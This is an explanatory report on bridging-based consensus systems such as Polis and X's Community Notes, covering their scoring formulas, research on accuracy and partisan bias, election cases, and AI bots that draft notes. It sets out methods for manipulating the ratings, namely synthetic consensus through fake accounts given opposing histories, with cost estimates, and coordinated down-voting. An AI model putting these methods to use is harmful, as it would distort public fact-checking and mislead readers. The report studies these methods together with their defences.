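If two groups have 100 voters each, a statement with 90 agreements in one group and 30 in the other scores 91/102 × 31/102, or 0.27. A statement with 60 agreements in each scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although both statements have 120 supporters out of 200.

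The result depends on how the voters are grouped. Suppose the 200 voters live in the city with the disputed bridge, 100 on each bank, and half of the voters on each bank are under 40. Each column of votes below covers 100 people.

| Statement | North bank | South bank | Score by bank | Under 40 | 40 and over | Score by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a cycle lane | 90 | 30 | 0.27 | 60 | 60 | 0.36 |
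| Run night buses | 60 | 60 | 0.36 | 90 | 30 | 0.27 |

From the same votes, the software identifies the night buses as the point of consensus if it divides people by bank, and the cycle lane if it divides them by age.

Polis draws its groups from the votes on all the statements, not from banks or ages, so a consultation with many statements about traffic will tend to split people by their views on traffic. Whoever supplies the statements therefore influences the groups as well as the options.

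The number of groups also depends partly on the software, though officials and journalists often present it as a discovery about the public. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis consultations, each with at least 100 participants. The software looks for between two and five groups, so it is not designed to find a single group. It also starts each calculation from the result of the previous one. When Gelauff repeated the grouping from the final votes without using earlier results, the number of groups matched the published number in only 70 of 112 consultations. Most of the others had more groups than published. Gelauff does not argue that the new numbers are better.

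Polis can also go wrong when the voting data are complete. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) applied Polis's method to a survey from the 2007 French presidential election in which 2,836 voters marked every candidate they approved of. Of these voters, 47 per cent approved of François Bayrou, a centrist, and his supporters were more divided over the other candidates than most candidates' supporters were. One would expect a bridging method to rank him near the top, but Polis's method ranked him 11th of 12 because of where it had drawn the line between groups.

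Blair and colleagues propose splitting voters in many ways instead of relying on one set of groups. For each statement, their method separates voters who approve of it from those who do not, then measures how much approval every other statement gets on both sides. A statement's final score is its average over all these splits. In the French data, this put Bayrou first. The rankings also changed less when the researchers deleted votes at random, which matters because people in a typical Polis consultation vote on only about 15 per cent of the possible statements. The method still assumes that the statements fairly represent the public's real divisions, so twenty near-copies of one statement would give that split twenty times the weight.

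Platforms also differ in how they combine the groups' approval rates. Polis multiplies them, while Remesh, which the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, takes the lowest. Blair and colleagues give an example in which the majority group makes up 70 per cent of voters, the minority makes up 30 per cent, and 60 per cent of all voters approve a statement. Remesh scores the statement highest if approval is 60 per cent in both groups. Polis scores it highest if the whole minority approves and only 43 per cent of the majority does. Both are reasonable measures of agreement, but a faction that knew which formula was in use would know which group to try to win over.

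*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether bridging rewards vagueness, since people can agree on a sentence that each of them reads differently. Across four Polis datasets, it found no significant link between how ambiguous a statement was and how well it bridged the two main groups. Concrete proposals that both groups could accept may matter more than ambiguity. Four datasets are too few to settle the question, and participants wrote the statements. They had less reason to be vague than a politician or a language model drafting to win approval would.

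### People who do not lie along the line

Community Notes has a more basic version of the grouping problem because it places everyone on a single line, which Selvam and colleagues say usually corresponds to political orientation. People who share an interest but are spread evenly across left and right will have no distinct position on that line as a group.

Suppose 100 people rate a note about a religious minority, fifty from each of two opposing groups. Ten people in each group belong to that minority. All twenty rate the note unhelpful, and the other eighty rate it helpful. Support is 80 per cent in both groups, so in the simplified calculation the note intercept is 0.63 and the note passes easily. The model cannot represent the fact that every rater from the minority rejected the note.

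Polis could do better here, but only if its groups happened to separate the minority from everyone else. It would then score the same votes at 0.04, compared with 0.62 if it split the voters into left and right.

X could add more dimensions to its model. It wrote in its early documentation that one was enough while there was little data and that it expected to add others later. Selvam and colleagues now give a different reason for staying with one, which is that a model with more dimensions might learn to bridge differences unrelated to people's convictions, such as whether they like jokes in a note. This is a fair concern, but it leaves X's operators to decide which disagreements get a dimension, and a minority that the model overlooks has no say in that decision.

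### Accuracy, trust and sharing

The notes that do appear are mostly good. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged nearly all of X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and another that found early notes and professional fact-checks agreed far more often than they disagreed. In a 2021 experiment, Jennifer Allen and colleagues found that small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched professional fact-checkers about as closely as the fact-checkers matched one another. But the researchers assembled those crowds and assigned them articles to judge, whereas X's raters choose what to rate.

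Experts who check published notes can measure how often those notes are wrong, but not how often false claims go without a note. Vaccine notes are also easier to get right, because most of the claims have a well-documented answer.

People of different political views trust notes more than plain warning labels, according to *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025). All three work at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. The main reason for this trust seems to be that a note explains what is wrong with a post and links to evidence. That reason supports explanations, which professional fact-checkers can also write, more than it supports bridging. But many readers distrust fact-checkers as a class, and for them the source of an explanation may matter as much as its content.

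Notes also reduce sharing, and Laprevotte reports that in earlier studies misleading posts with a note received 45 to 62 per cent fewer reshares. But a post typically gets about 80 per cent of its engagement before its note appears, so a note that halves the rest removes only about a tenth of the total. This may be why a study of the programme's gradual introduction found little overall reduction in engagement with misinformation.

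Estimates of the delay between a post and its note vary widely. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median of 15.6 hours in the year to March 2025, while Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours and Fortune's figure for 2025 was 14 days. Averages are higher partly because a few notes take very long to appear. Even by the shortest estimate, a note typically appears after most people have seen the post.

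### Who gets corrected

In 2025 Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand reported that Community Notes had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not noticeably over-represented among X's users. They concluded that Republicans share more misleading posts. The old accusation of liberal bias is harder to make against these notes because people on both sides had to approve them.

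It is still possible, however. The scoring rule only compares notes that somebody has written, and Laprevotte cites evidence that contributors mostly flag and rate posts they disagree with. If more of the active writers lean left, more notes on Republican posts will reach the raters, and more will pass even if the raters are fair. The worked example also shows that a note can pass without majority support from one of the sides. De la Fuente and colleagues say that some right-leaning users accuse left-leaning groups of trying to bias the system, but that there is little evidence for this so far.

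The gap could also understate the real difference. If one party's supporters firmly believe a false claim, they will vote down the corrections, and the claim will never be counted. The ratio is good evidence that the difference does not come only from biased raters, but it is much weaker evidence of how much falsehood each party spreads, because it depends on who writes notes and which notes the other side will tolerate.

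Raters may also adapt to the rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after X replaced simple majority voting with bridging. The algorithm's estimates of polarisation fell for both notes and contributors. This would be encouraging if people had learned to write for their opponents, but estimates from the algorithm itself cannot show whether anyone's opinions changed.

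### How much goes uncorrected

X had received 1.85 million notes by late January 2025. Selvam and colleagues counted 7.9 per cent of them as rated helpful, 4.0 per cent as rated unhelpful and 88.1 per cent as undecided. About 60 per cent of individual ratings were "helpful", so the raters were not especially harsh. Publication has since become a little more common. X published 10.7 per cent of the 857,256 notes that Laprevotte studied from November 2025 to August 2026.

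The share of false posts that carry a note is a more useful measure than the share of notes that are published, since some notes are wrong and others correct posts that were never misleading. NewsGuard's October 2026 study of the midterms started from false posts and found that X's notes missed 93.1 per cent of false claims. The Straits Times reports that only 13 of the posts carried a note, and that Elon Musk, X's owner, had advanced at least four of the false claims, none of which X's notes corrected. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the figure describes prominent election falsehoods, not everything false on X.

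A false post can lack a note because nobody wrote one or because raters didn't agree on one. De la Fuente and colleagues examined fifty widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about two hurricanes in 2024. Ten per cent had a visible note, and half of the rest had a proposed note that never appeared. In a similar sample about the man who shot at Donald Trump that July, just over 20 per cent had a visible note, but only about 15 per cent of the rest had a proposed one, so the main problem after the shooting was that too few people wrote notes.

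During elections, accurate notes are often written but not shown. Social Media Today reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election and found that 209 had accurate notes that were not displayed. De la Fuente and colleagues examined the 25 proposed notes on that election with the most ratings and judged eleven to be accurate and needed. X had published two of those eleven.

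Some notes stall only because they have too few ratings. Laprevotte found 529,847 undecided notes that met the main model's other requirements but fell short on the intercept. A third of them would pass if further ratings resembled the ones they already had. But among the older notes in this third, 44 per cent received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

### The Los Angeles count

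Los Angeles held a mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. In the following days, posts on X claimed that an update had added 24,000 votes to the count and that none had gone to Spencer Pratt, the leading Republican. *Spencer Pratt didn't receive zero votes in LA ballot drop* (McCullough, 2026), a fact-check published by PolitiFact, found the claim false. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals shortly before Pratt's, and somebody had taken a screenshot in between. Pratt received 21,870 votes in that update, more than either of his main rivals. Trump had said that the federal prosecutor's office in Los Angeles was investigating fraud in the election. The prosecutor also examined the county's records and called the claim false.

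DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes by volunteers and AI bots on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes debunked the claim, many with links to official results, and eight argued that it was true, but X published none of the 60.

A public dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones put nearly all of these notes in the deadlocked category, so a shortage of ratings was not the cause. DiResta, who studies online rumours, concludes that when a political faction is motivated to believe a claim, it can effectively veto a basic fact-check by disagreeing with it. This is an inference, because the published figures do not break the ratings down by viewpoint factor, but it fits the formula. In the worked example, the side that rejected the note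 had only ten raters against ninety.

Thousands of people who sincerely believed that the count was rigged could have produced the same deadlock by rating honestly, without anyone organising it. That would not be capture as defined here, because no faction gained control. But since the system publishes nothing by default, a faction would need to do little to cause a deadlock on a subject like this one.

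After building a tool to draft election notes, DiResta wrote in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that requiring consensus makes Community Notes look more legitimate, but that even well-supported corrections often fail to appear on intensely partisan subjects. DiResta still supports Community Notes alongside professional fact-checking, and says it works well on scams, fake images and miracle cures, which no party has a stake in defending.

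### Publishing by precedent

In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed a method meant to publish more notes without weakening the requirement for agreement. X would compare each new note with notes it has already published. If the new note had stronger backing than several of those did, X would publish it, whatever its intercept.

The comparison uses eight measurements, four for each side of the political line:

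- how strongly raters on that side supported the note, relative to how they usually rate;
- how strongly they opposed it;
- how many of them rated it;
- how many of those were far from the centre.

A new note must match or beat five earlier published notes on all eight measurements. X would hold it back if any note that raters had rejected matched or beat it on all eight. The note also needs a minimum level of support, equal to about eight typical ratings, and it must still qualify after the program adds one imaginary hostile rating to either side.

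Laprevotte replayed the rule on the 857,256 recent notes. The rule selected about three quarters of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others. For notes that both selected, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

To judge quality, Laprevotte used ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random, since people who seek out a note often have a stake in it. These contributors rated the added notes helpful 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.5 per cent for the notes that only X had published and 90.8 per cent for all of X's published notes. About a third of the added notes would have failed the rule by two weeks after their creation, when X makes a note's status final, so X would have to keep rechecking them. A replay cannot show how people would have rated a note after seeing it in public. The rule would make it harder for a few accounts to suppress a note but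 easier for them to promote one.

The proposal is a good solution for notes that never get the ratings they need, but it would probably not have helped in Los Angeles. A new note qualifies only if it faces no more opposition on either side than the earlier notes it relies on, and a correction that much of one camp rejects will seldom meet that condition. In the replay, the notes that the rule added were much less contested than those that only X had published, with a median of 6.4 per cent "not helpful" ratings compared with 15 per cent.

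To publish the Los Angeles corrections, X would have to accept less agreement between the opposing groups or let evidence override the raters. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that readers trust notes partly because so few address divisive subjects, and that publishing more notes on those subjects could reduce this trust. They have not tested this, but if they are right, notes on election fraud would make readers somewhat less likely to believe notes on scams and vaccines.

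## How a small group can fake or block agreement

X's program infers viewpoints from past ratings alone, so it treats two accounts with opposite rating histories as opponents even if the same person runs both. If that person has both accounts rate a note helpful, the formula registers agreement across camps. Selvam and colleagues call such agreement, when coordinated accounts produce it, synthetic consensus. A faction can also keep a correction it dislikes from appearing by withholding agreement. Researchers have so far shown faking only in simulation, but attempts at blocking have been found on the live site.

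### Faking agreement

In the earlier worked example, a note with ninety supporters at −0.5 and ten opponents at +0.5 failed with an intercept of 0.33. Adding two accounts at +0.5 that rate the note helpful raises the intercept to 0.41 in the simplified calculation, which is above the threshold. The note would still fail because the line is too steep for X's limit on the viewpoint factor, but adding eleven such accounts instead of two would flatten the line enough for the note to pass.

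Bridging is still harder to attack than majority voting, because identical fake accounts achieve nothing. The attacker needs accounts with believable records on both sides. Selvam and colleagues tested whether anyone could obtain them, using a copy of X's public data from January 2025 with 126.9 million ratings. They added a hundred invented accounts and gave each one a rating history meant to place it at a chosen point on the line. The accounts ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, well to either side of the centre.

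The researchers then calculated how many well-placed ratings each note less than two weeks old would need to reach an intercept of 0.40. They excluded older notes because X locks their status. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten ratings.

| Notes with an intercept below | Accounts placed between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts placed between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (clearly rejected) | 0% | 0% |
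| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (everything under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Selvam and colleagues emphasise a figure of 10.7 per cent of notes below the median score. This assumes accounts further from the centre than the invented ones got, so 7.0 per cent is better supported. Many notes just under the threshold are sound and only lack ratings, so the 31.6 per cent is not a count of falsehoods that someone could have published. The attack could not get notes published if raters had clearly rejected them, which suggests that an attacker of this kind would struggle to publish an absurd note, though they can push a doubtful one over the threshold.

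The estimated cost is about $30 a note. That pays for ten accounts with a phone number at $3 a month each, plus fifty cents for the time to cast ten ratings. It leaves out the work of giving each account a history. The invented accounts had a hundred ratings each, which would add $50 at the same rate, and X requires accounts to be at least six months old. But a faction could use the same accounts on many notes, and a political campaign or a government could easily afford even several times the estimate.

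Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note sits close to −0.5 and calls it helpful. Almost any tilt of the line fits points this close together, and the penalties on large values keep it nearly flat. Then somebody at −1 calls the note unhelpful. Without the penalties, the best-fitting line would now climb from 0 at −1 to 1 at −0.5 and reach 2 at the centre, twice the highest possible rating. The penalties reduce this a great deal, but the intercept can still end up higher than before. In effect, one hostile rating from the far end counts as evidence that people at the other end would like the note, although none of them has rated it. X's requirement of "helpful" ratings from both sides should stop such a note from appearing, but the researchers still regard the effect as a fault in the formula.

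All these results come from the core formula, with only the attacker adding ratings. On the live site, a note that appears draws new ratings, and a bad one may then stop being shown. The count of added ratings also stops once the intercept reaches 0.40, without checking the note's viewpoint factor or X's other safeguards. Other simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. For example, the researchers added the best single rating at each step, and a smarter search might succeed with fewer ratings. They changed nothing on the live site and do not report a case of anyone faking agreement there.

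### Blocking agreement

A group can block agreement without impostors, because people who really belong to one side can vote "not helpful" on every correction that hurts it. In the second worked example, a note had 60 per cent support on each side and an intercept of 0.43. If each side has fifty raters, six more "not helpful" ratings from one side bring the intercept just under 0.40. X sometimes keeps displaying a note until its intercept falls below a slightly lower threshold, such as 0.39, in which case blocking it takes eight such ratings.

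A group that blocks a note is also less likely to be caught than one that fakes agreement. A note published through faked agreement is public, so anyone can dispute it, while only contributors see a blocked note. Around nine in ten notes never appear, so a blocked one looks normal.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, investigated how large a hostile group would have to be. Nobody can say for certain which notes on X deserve to appear, so they simulated a platform and set the true quality of its 20,000 notes themselves. They had 10,750 simulated raters give these notes about 1.8 million ratings, in a pattern copied from X's data, and ran X's open-source algorithm on the ratings.

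The algorithm withheld many helpful notes even in tests without hostile raters. In a preliminary test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm withheld only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as they are on X, it withheld 30 to 40 per cent, even though every rater was honest and the raters were not divided into camps. It withheld more than 40 per cent in most other conditions, and more than 80 per cent when raters differed widely in how generously they rated.

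The opposite error was common too. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the published notes fell short of the true standard, rising to nearly 80 per cent when the notes were highly polarised. In the calmer conditions these were mostly near misses, and the published notes were on average only about 1 per cent less helpful than under perfect scoring. The withheld notes are the bigger worry. They also make campaigns harder to detect, because if a third of the good notes can go unpublished even when raters are honest, a missing note is weak evidence that somebody blocked it.

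The researchers then told some raters to vote down helpful notes from one side of the line and otherwise behave normally. When these raters made up about 20 per cent of the total, almost none of the targeted notes that deserved to appear did, while notes from the other side appeared as usual. A smaller group was enough if the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by side. Depending on the conditions, 5 to 19 per cent of raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

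X has a filter that should catch such people by dropping raters whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. It worked well while hostile raters were fairly few. In a version of the experiment where hostile raters voted down helpful notes of every kind, the filter stopped working once they reached about 12 per cent, because by then their votes were shaping the verdicts the filter judged them against.

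X's data from June 2025 included 1.15 million raters, so 5 to 20 per cent would be roughly 58,000 to 230,000 people, far more than in any known campaign. A real faction would probably need fewer people, because it can concentrate on the few notes it cares about, whereas the simulation scattered its hostile raters at random. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, and 20 per cent of that is about eighteen. The simulation never tested a concentrated group, however, so it does not show that eighteen people would be enough.

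*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 184 million ratings and found that a fifth of raters supplied around four fifths of them. The busiest raters were more politically polarised than contributors overall and repeatedly rated notes on posts by the same authors. When the researchers reran X's published program with a different pool of raters, the set of visible notes changed substantially, and the result often depended on a few dozen very active raters.

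A few dozen enthusiasts, each following their own convictions, can tilt what millions of readers see without using any fake accounts. This report calls that bias, because they share no plan. But a faction can exploit it by recruiting some of these enthusiasts or having its own members join them, which is easier than running thousands of accounts.

### Notes that disappear after display

A note can lose its "helpful" status after X has displayed it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and the middle of 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2 per cent) later lost that status and disappeared.

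Displaying a note seems to trigger the ratings that make it disappear. The number of ratings jumped by 39 per cent as soon as a note appeared. The jump was 90 per cent for notes that later disappeared and 17 per cent for notes that lasted. Most of the new ratings were favourable. Raters whose rating records resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while those with opposing records became more hostile. These opponents gave only 8 per cent of the ratings in the eight hours around display, but their votes count heavily because the formula looks for agreement between opposing sides.

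Notes were more likely to disappear if they were about health or politics, or if they were on posts by verified users or people with many followers. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors disappeared more often than notes on posts by right-leaning ones, so if partisans were pulling notes down, they were on both sides.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that the losses reflect polarised or strategic rating more than poor notes. When they reran the algorithm without the ratings that opponents gave after display, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose more than those of the notes that lasted. This is weak evidence on its own, because removing the critics from a test of agreement between critics and supporters tends to improve the result, whether or not the critics were right. A more persuasive finding is that opponents turned against notes that cited high-quality sources at least as much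 as against the rest. Even so, the researchers say that their data cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordination. Some of the notes may also have qualified on a handful of early ratings and deserved to disappear once more people had rated them. The data end in July 2024, and X has changed its algorithm since.

### Campaigns on the live site

Britain held a general election that same July. Indicator later found five accounts that had worked together to remove notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party and its candidates. The five accounts voted down 97 per cent of the corrective notes on those tweets. They also wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which X provides for arguing that a post is not misleading, and sometimes used identical text. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.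 Indicator suggests that nobody had documented an organised political campaign to manipulate Community Notes before.

The identical wording is better evidence of coordination than the 97 per cent, because a committed Conservative acting alone might also have voted down nearly every correction of the party's leader. It is less clear whether the accounts changed much. The notes on these tweets lost their "helpful" status more often than usual, and Indicator infers that even a small group can be fairly effective. But Chuai and colleagues found that notes on political posts by prominent people disappear more often anyway, so part of the excess may be unrelated to the five accounts. Five hostile ratings can remove a note's "helpful" status if it has only just qualified, but not if it has broad support.

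Nobody has established who ran the accounts, or whether it was one person or five. The Conservative Party, the Labour Party and X did not answer Indicator's questions before publication. The group did not always succeed, and some of its arguments against notes were correct. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this was an attempt at capture with clear intent, an uncertain effect and no lasting control.

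The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra instead asked its subscribers to vote down a note. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that the note contradicted the channel's claim that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine in a phone call with President Johnson. Such an appeal takes almost no preparation, and the people who respond are real, with separate phone numbers and ordinary rating histories. But outsiders can read a public appeal, and CJR's reporters found other appeals by searching for the phrases such channels use. That search would not have found a private chat group.

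### What X has done about it

X uses several safeguards on top of the formula. One detects accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and can discard those ratings or recompute the scores without them. Selvam and colleagues consider this the most direct answer to synthetic consensus, because a group that uses the same accounts on note after note leaves an increasingly obvious pattern. It should work less well against Telegram subscribers who turn up for only one note. Sincere partisans also rate alike, so X has to decide how much similarity is suspicious, and a strict threshold would exclude real people's ratings.

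Requiring at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the line stops a camp from publishing notes by itself. It does little against an attacker who fakes opponents, because that attacker already has accounts on both sides. Selvam and colleagues estimate that the requirement adds at most a few ratings to the number needed.

X also recomputes each note's score without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to gather more ratings. With 1.3 million raters, this excludes about 1,300 people, more than enough to cover the few dozen who worried Nudo and colleagues. But the check can only delay notes that the busiest raters have helped, not restore notes they have voted down.

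Selvam and colleagues added a further check, which X now uses. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. The program calculates a second score only from these ratings, and if it differs too much from the ordinary score, the note does not appear. An attacker cannot choose which notes X will ask their accounts to rate, so if X asked 1 per cent of raters about each note, the attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts. The estimated cost would rise from about $30 to about $3,000.

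That figure comes from the researchers' cost model, and the 1 per cent is only an illustration. Selvam and colleagues do not report how many attacks any of these safeguards has stopped in practice. Most of the researchers work on Community Notes, so outsiders are for now largely relying on X's own account of its defences.

Most of these measures guard against publishing the wrong notes. The minimum on each side, the check on busy raters and the solicited score can each hold a note back, but none of them can publish one that a faction has voted down. Only the search for similar accounts can help get a blocked note published, by discarding the hostile ratings. Each extra requirement also delays honest notes. X has put most of its effort into stopping groups from getting the wrong notes published, which is the attack researchers have simulated, but the attempts found on its site were to block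 notes.

Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in how many notes from one side get published. In their simulation, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20 per cent to about 1 per cent, which would be hard to miss. But the algorithm's own estimates of which side a note belongs to become less accurate under attack, so somebody would have to classify the notes independently. This check could also miss a group that attacked only the notes on 84 tweets, because the overall figures would not change much.

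### Giving better raters more weight

Once the current formula has allowed for generosity and viewpoint, it gives every rater the same influence on a note's intercept. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose changing that by adding one number per rater, ρ_u:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

The new number measures how closely a person's ratings follow the quality of notes, after the model has subtracted the effects of that person's generosity and viewpoint. The model estimates quality from everyone's ratings. Everyone starts at 1, and the number falls for people who vote purely by party, at random or always "helpful", so they lose influence. Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election. The median rater stayed at about 1, while the lowest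 1 per cent fell to 0.48 or less and the highest 1 per cent rose to at least 1.45. For people with more than 500 ratings, estimates from two random halves of their ratings agreed closely, so the number seems to measure a stable trait.

For notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, the new method needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than the current formula to reach the same accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy against each method's own later estimate, so a method could score well by settling quickly on the wrong answer. They therefore also tested the methods on artificial data in which they knew each note's true quality. When 30 per cent of the raters in that data were bad, the new method's error was about a quarter lower than the current formula's.

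To test coordinated blocking, the researchers formed a hundred hostile groups from real raters with established records. Every group gave the lowest rating to well-regarded notes from the opposite side. The attacked scores moved less under the new method than under the current formula, by 8.2 per cent for groups of ten, 38.8 per cent for groups of forty and 31.4 per cent for groups of eighty. The British operation, with five accounts, was closest in size to the groups of ten, where the method helped least. The researchers measured how far scores moved, so their results don't show how many notes would have stayed on display.

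Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a faction could build up a good reputation by rating honestly and then use it to rate a few targets dishonestly. A large enough group could also shift the quality estimates used to judge everyone's reputation, which is how X's existing filter failed in the simulation by Truong and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues suggest letting old ratings count for less over time, so that nobody could rely on an early record. Another option is to start newcomers at 0 and make them earn their influence, which would resist manipulation better but slow the scoring of new notes.

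Another question is whether some people's agreement should count for more than others'. Goyal and colleagues answer that rating notes is a way of pooling information rather than an election, and that it is normal to weight people by their record when doing this. They also checked for political bias and found average weights of 0.98 on one side of the political divide and 1.01 on the other. This is a reasonable defence if notes claim only to be accurate. But X presents them as what people who usually disagree can accept, and it is odd, given that description, for one person's acceptance to count three times as much as another's.

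The check for bias also covers only the left-right line the formula already measures. The twenty members of a religious minority in the earlier example disagreed with everyone else for reasons unrelated to left and right. The new method would count that disagreement as a failure to recognise a good note. If they disagreed this way on many notes, their ratings would lose weight, and the next note about them would pass even more easily.

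## Who writes the notes that people rate

Raters on Community Notes can only approve or reject notes that have already been written, so whoever drafts the notes decides what raters can agree on.

Suppose the city with the disputed bridge has opened a cycle lane across it, and a post says that cycling accidents there have doubled in a year. The police figures bear this out. Two people could each write an accurate note:

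- A note about traffic: accidents rose from four to eight, but three times as many people now cycle across, so the risk per trip has fallen by a third.
- A note about deaths: accidents rose from four to eight, and two of the eight killed the cyclist, after ten years without a death.

Readers of the traffic note will conclude that the lane made cycling safer, and readers of the note about deaths will probably conclude the opposite. Raters on both banks could honestly call either one helpful. If only the traffic note exists, X can publish that note or nothing. A rater who knows about the deaths can write another note, but most raters know little about the bridge beyond what they read in the note. Bridging tests whether both camps accept a note's contents, so it does little about omissions. The drafter also chooses which posts get a note, and a faction that controlled the drafting could do a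 lot of damage without writing anything false.

### From volunteers to bots

A small minority of volunteers always wrote many of the notes. Indicator reported that in 2024 the top 1 per cent of authors wrote almost a third of the notes that X displayed, and the top 7.5 per cent wrote half. But these authors were separate people who picked their own subjects.

In the summer of 2025, X invited developers to build bots that write notes. The bots would have to "earn the ability to write notes", according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, made the case for the change in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argued that people trust notes because of who evaluates them, not who drafts them, so language models could safely write notes as long as only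 humans rated them.

X admitted the first bot on 2 September 2025. By November, eight AI accounts were writing between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes the public saw each day (Tow Center, *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers*, CJR, 2025). One of them, which X called Zesty Walnut Grackle, was already the programme's most prolific contributor. It had submitted 1,143 notes in eleven weeks, and X had displayed 174 of them, compared with 105 from the most successful human (Mantzarlis, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, 2025).

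In February 2026 AI wrote about 23 per cent of displayed notes, and Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, predicted that its share would reach half by December. It passed half in May, when Indicator found that eight AI accounts had written 50.3 per cent of displayed notes.

In September 2026, six engineers on the Community Notes team published *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper about their own system, the Community Writer. They reported that it wrote 52 per cent of all the notes X displayed over four weeks in June.

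### Inside the Community Writer

The Community Writer gets its posts through the AI Note Writer API, the interface X offers to every bot. The API sorts posts into four feeds. A post enters when users press a button to request a note or otherwise signal doubt, such as by asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. The smallest feed has the posts with the strongest demand for notes, about 430 a day. The largest, which is open only to bots with a good record, has about 24,400. Posts also reach the largest feed sooner, at a median age of three hours compared with ten for the smallest.

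A program called the Notable Post Model then estimates how likely each post is to end up with a note that raters find helpful. It uses the post's views, reposts, text and language, and the author's followers and history of notes. It lets through 17 per cent of posts in the largest feed. To measure what the filter loses, Miller and colleagues looked at posts on which notes by human volunteers had been displayed. The largest feed contained 73 per cent of those posts before filtering and 56 per cent afterwards, though some of the lost posts are recovered through smaller feeds, where the filter is looser.

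The filter selects for agreement among raters, not for how false or potentially harmful the post is. A model trained this way should tend to skip subjects on which raters usually deadlock, such as the Los Angeles vote count. This is an inference from the design, since Miller and colleagues don't report results by how divisive a subject is.

Two models write the drafts: Grok 4.20, which works from a long prompt, and CN Grok, a custom version that X trained further on Community Notes data and that needs only a short prompt. Both search the web and X, and both may write nothing if the post needs no correction or they can't find good sources. Each produces up to three drafts, and a small model called ClaimOpinion picks the best of each set. ClaimOpinion learned from raters' past verdicts to favour notes that address the claim without adding opinion.

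The surviving drafts go through three more filters. The first two mostly test whether the note will pass. One is another custom Grok model, which predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful and is stricter when fewer users have asked for a note. The other compares the draft with a hundred recent successes and a hundred recent failures. The third filter tests evidence on posts with pictures or video. It compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, so a note calling a picture old has to link to the same picture.

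Over four weeks in June, the system drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000. X displayed about 3,600 of those. Software discarded about five of every six drafts before any rater saw them.

The system can also withdraw a note after submitting it. Once a note has three ratings, a Deletion Model checks it every minute. The model receives the number of ratings of each kind from either side of X's political line and from the middle, and it deletes notes that look unlikely to succeed. This is a reasonable way to save volunteers' time, since a note generally needs at least ten ratings to appear. But three or four hostile raters who arrive early might get a note deleted that later raters would have accepted. That would take far less effort than the blocking campaigns in the simulations. Miller and colleagues don't test for this. The system does try again on some posts after one hour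 and after three.

Finally, raters' verdicts helped to train the post filter, ClaimOpinion, the helpfulness filter, the Deletion Model and CN Grok itself. Li and colleagues had sketched a method for training on ratings, called reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model first learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft. The program uses those predictions to estimate the draft's note intercept, then rewards the writing model if the estimate is high. Miller and colleagues say only that CN Grok's training used information about what people had found helpful, so it's unclear how closely X followed this method.

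By X's measures, this works well. The Community Writer submitted 41 per cent of proposed notes in June but used only 22 per cent of the ratings. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, its note came first 60 per cent of the time.

### What raters make of AI notes

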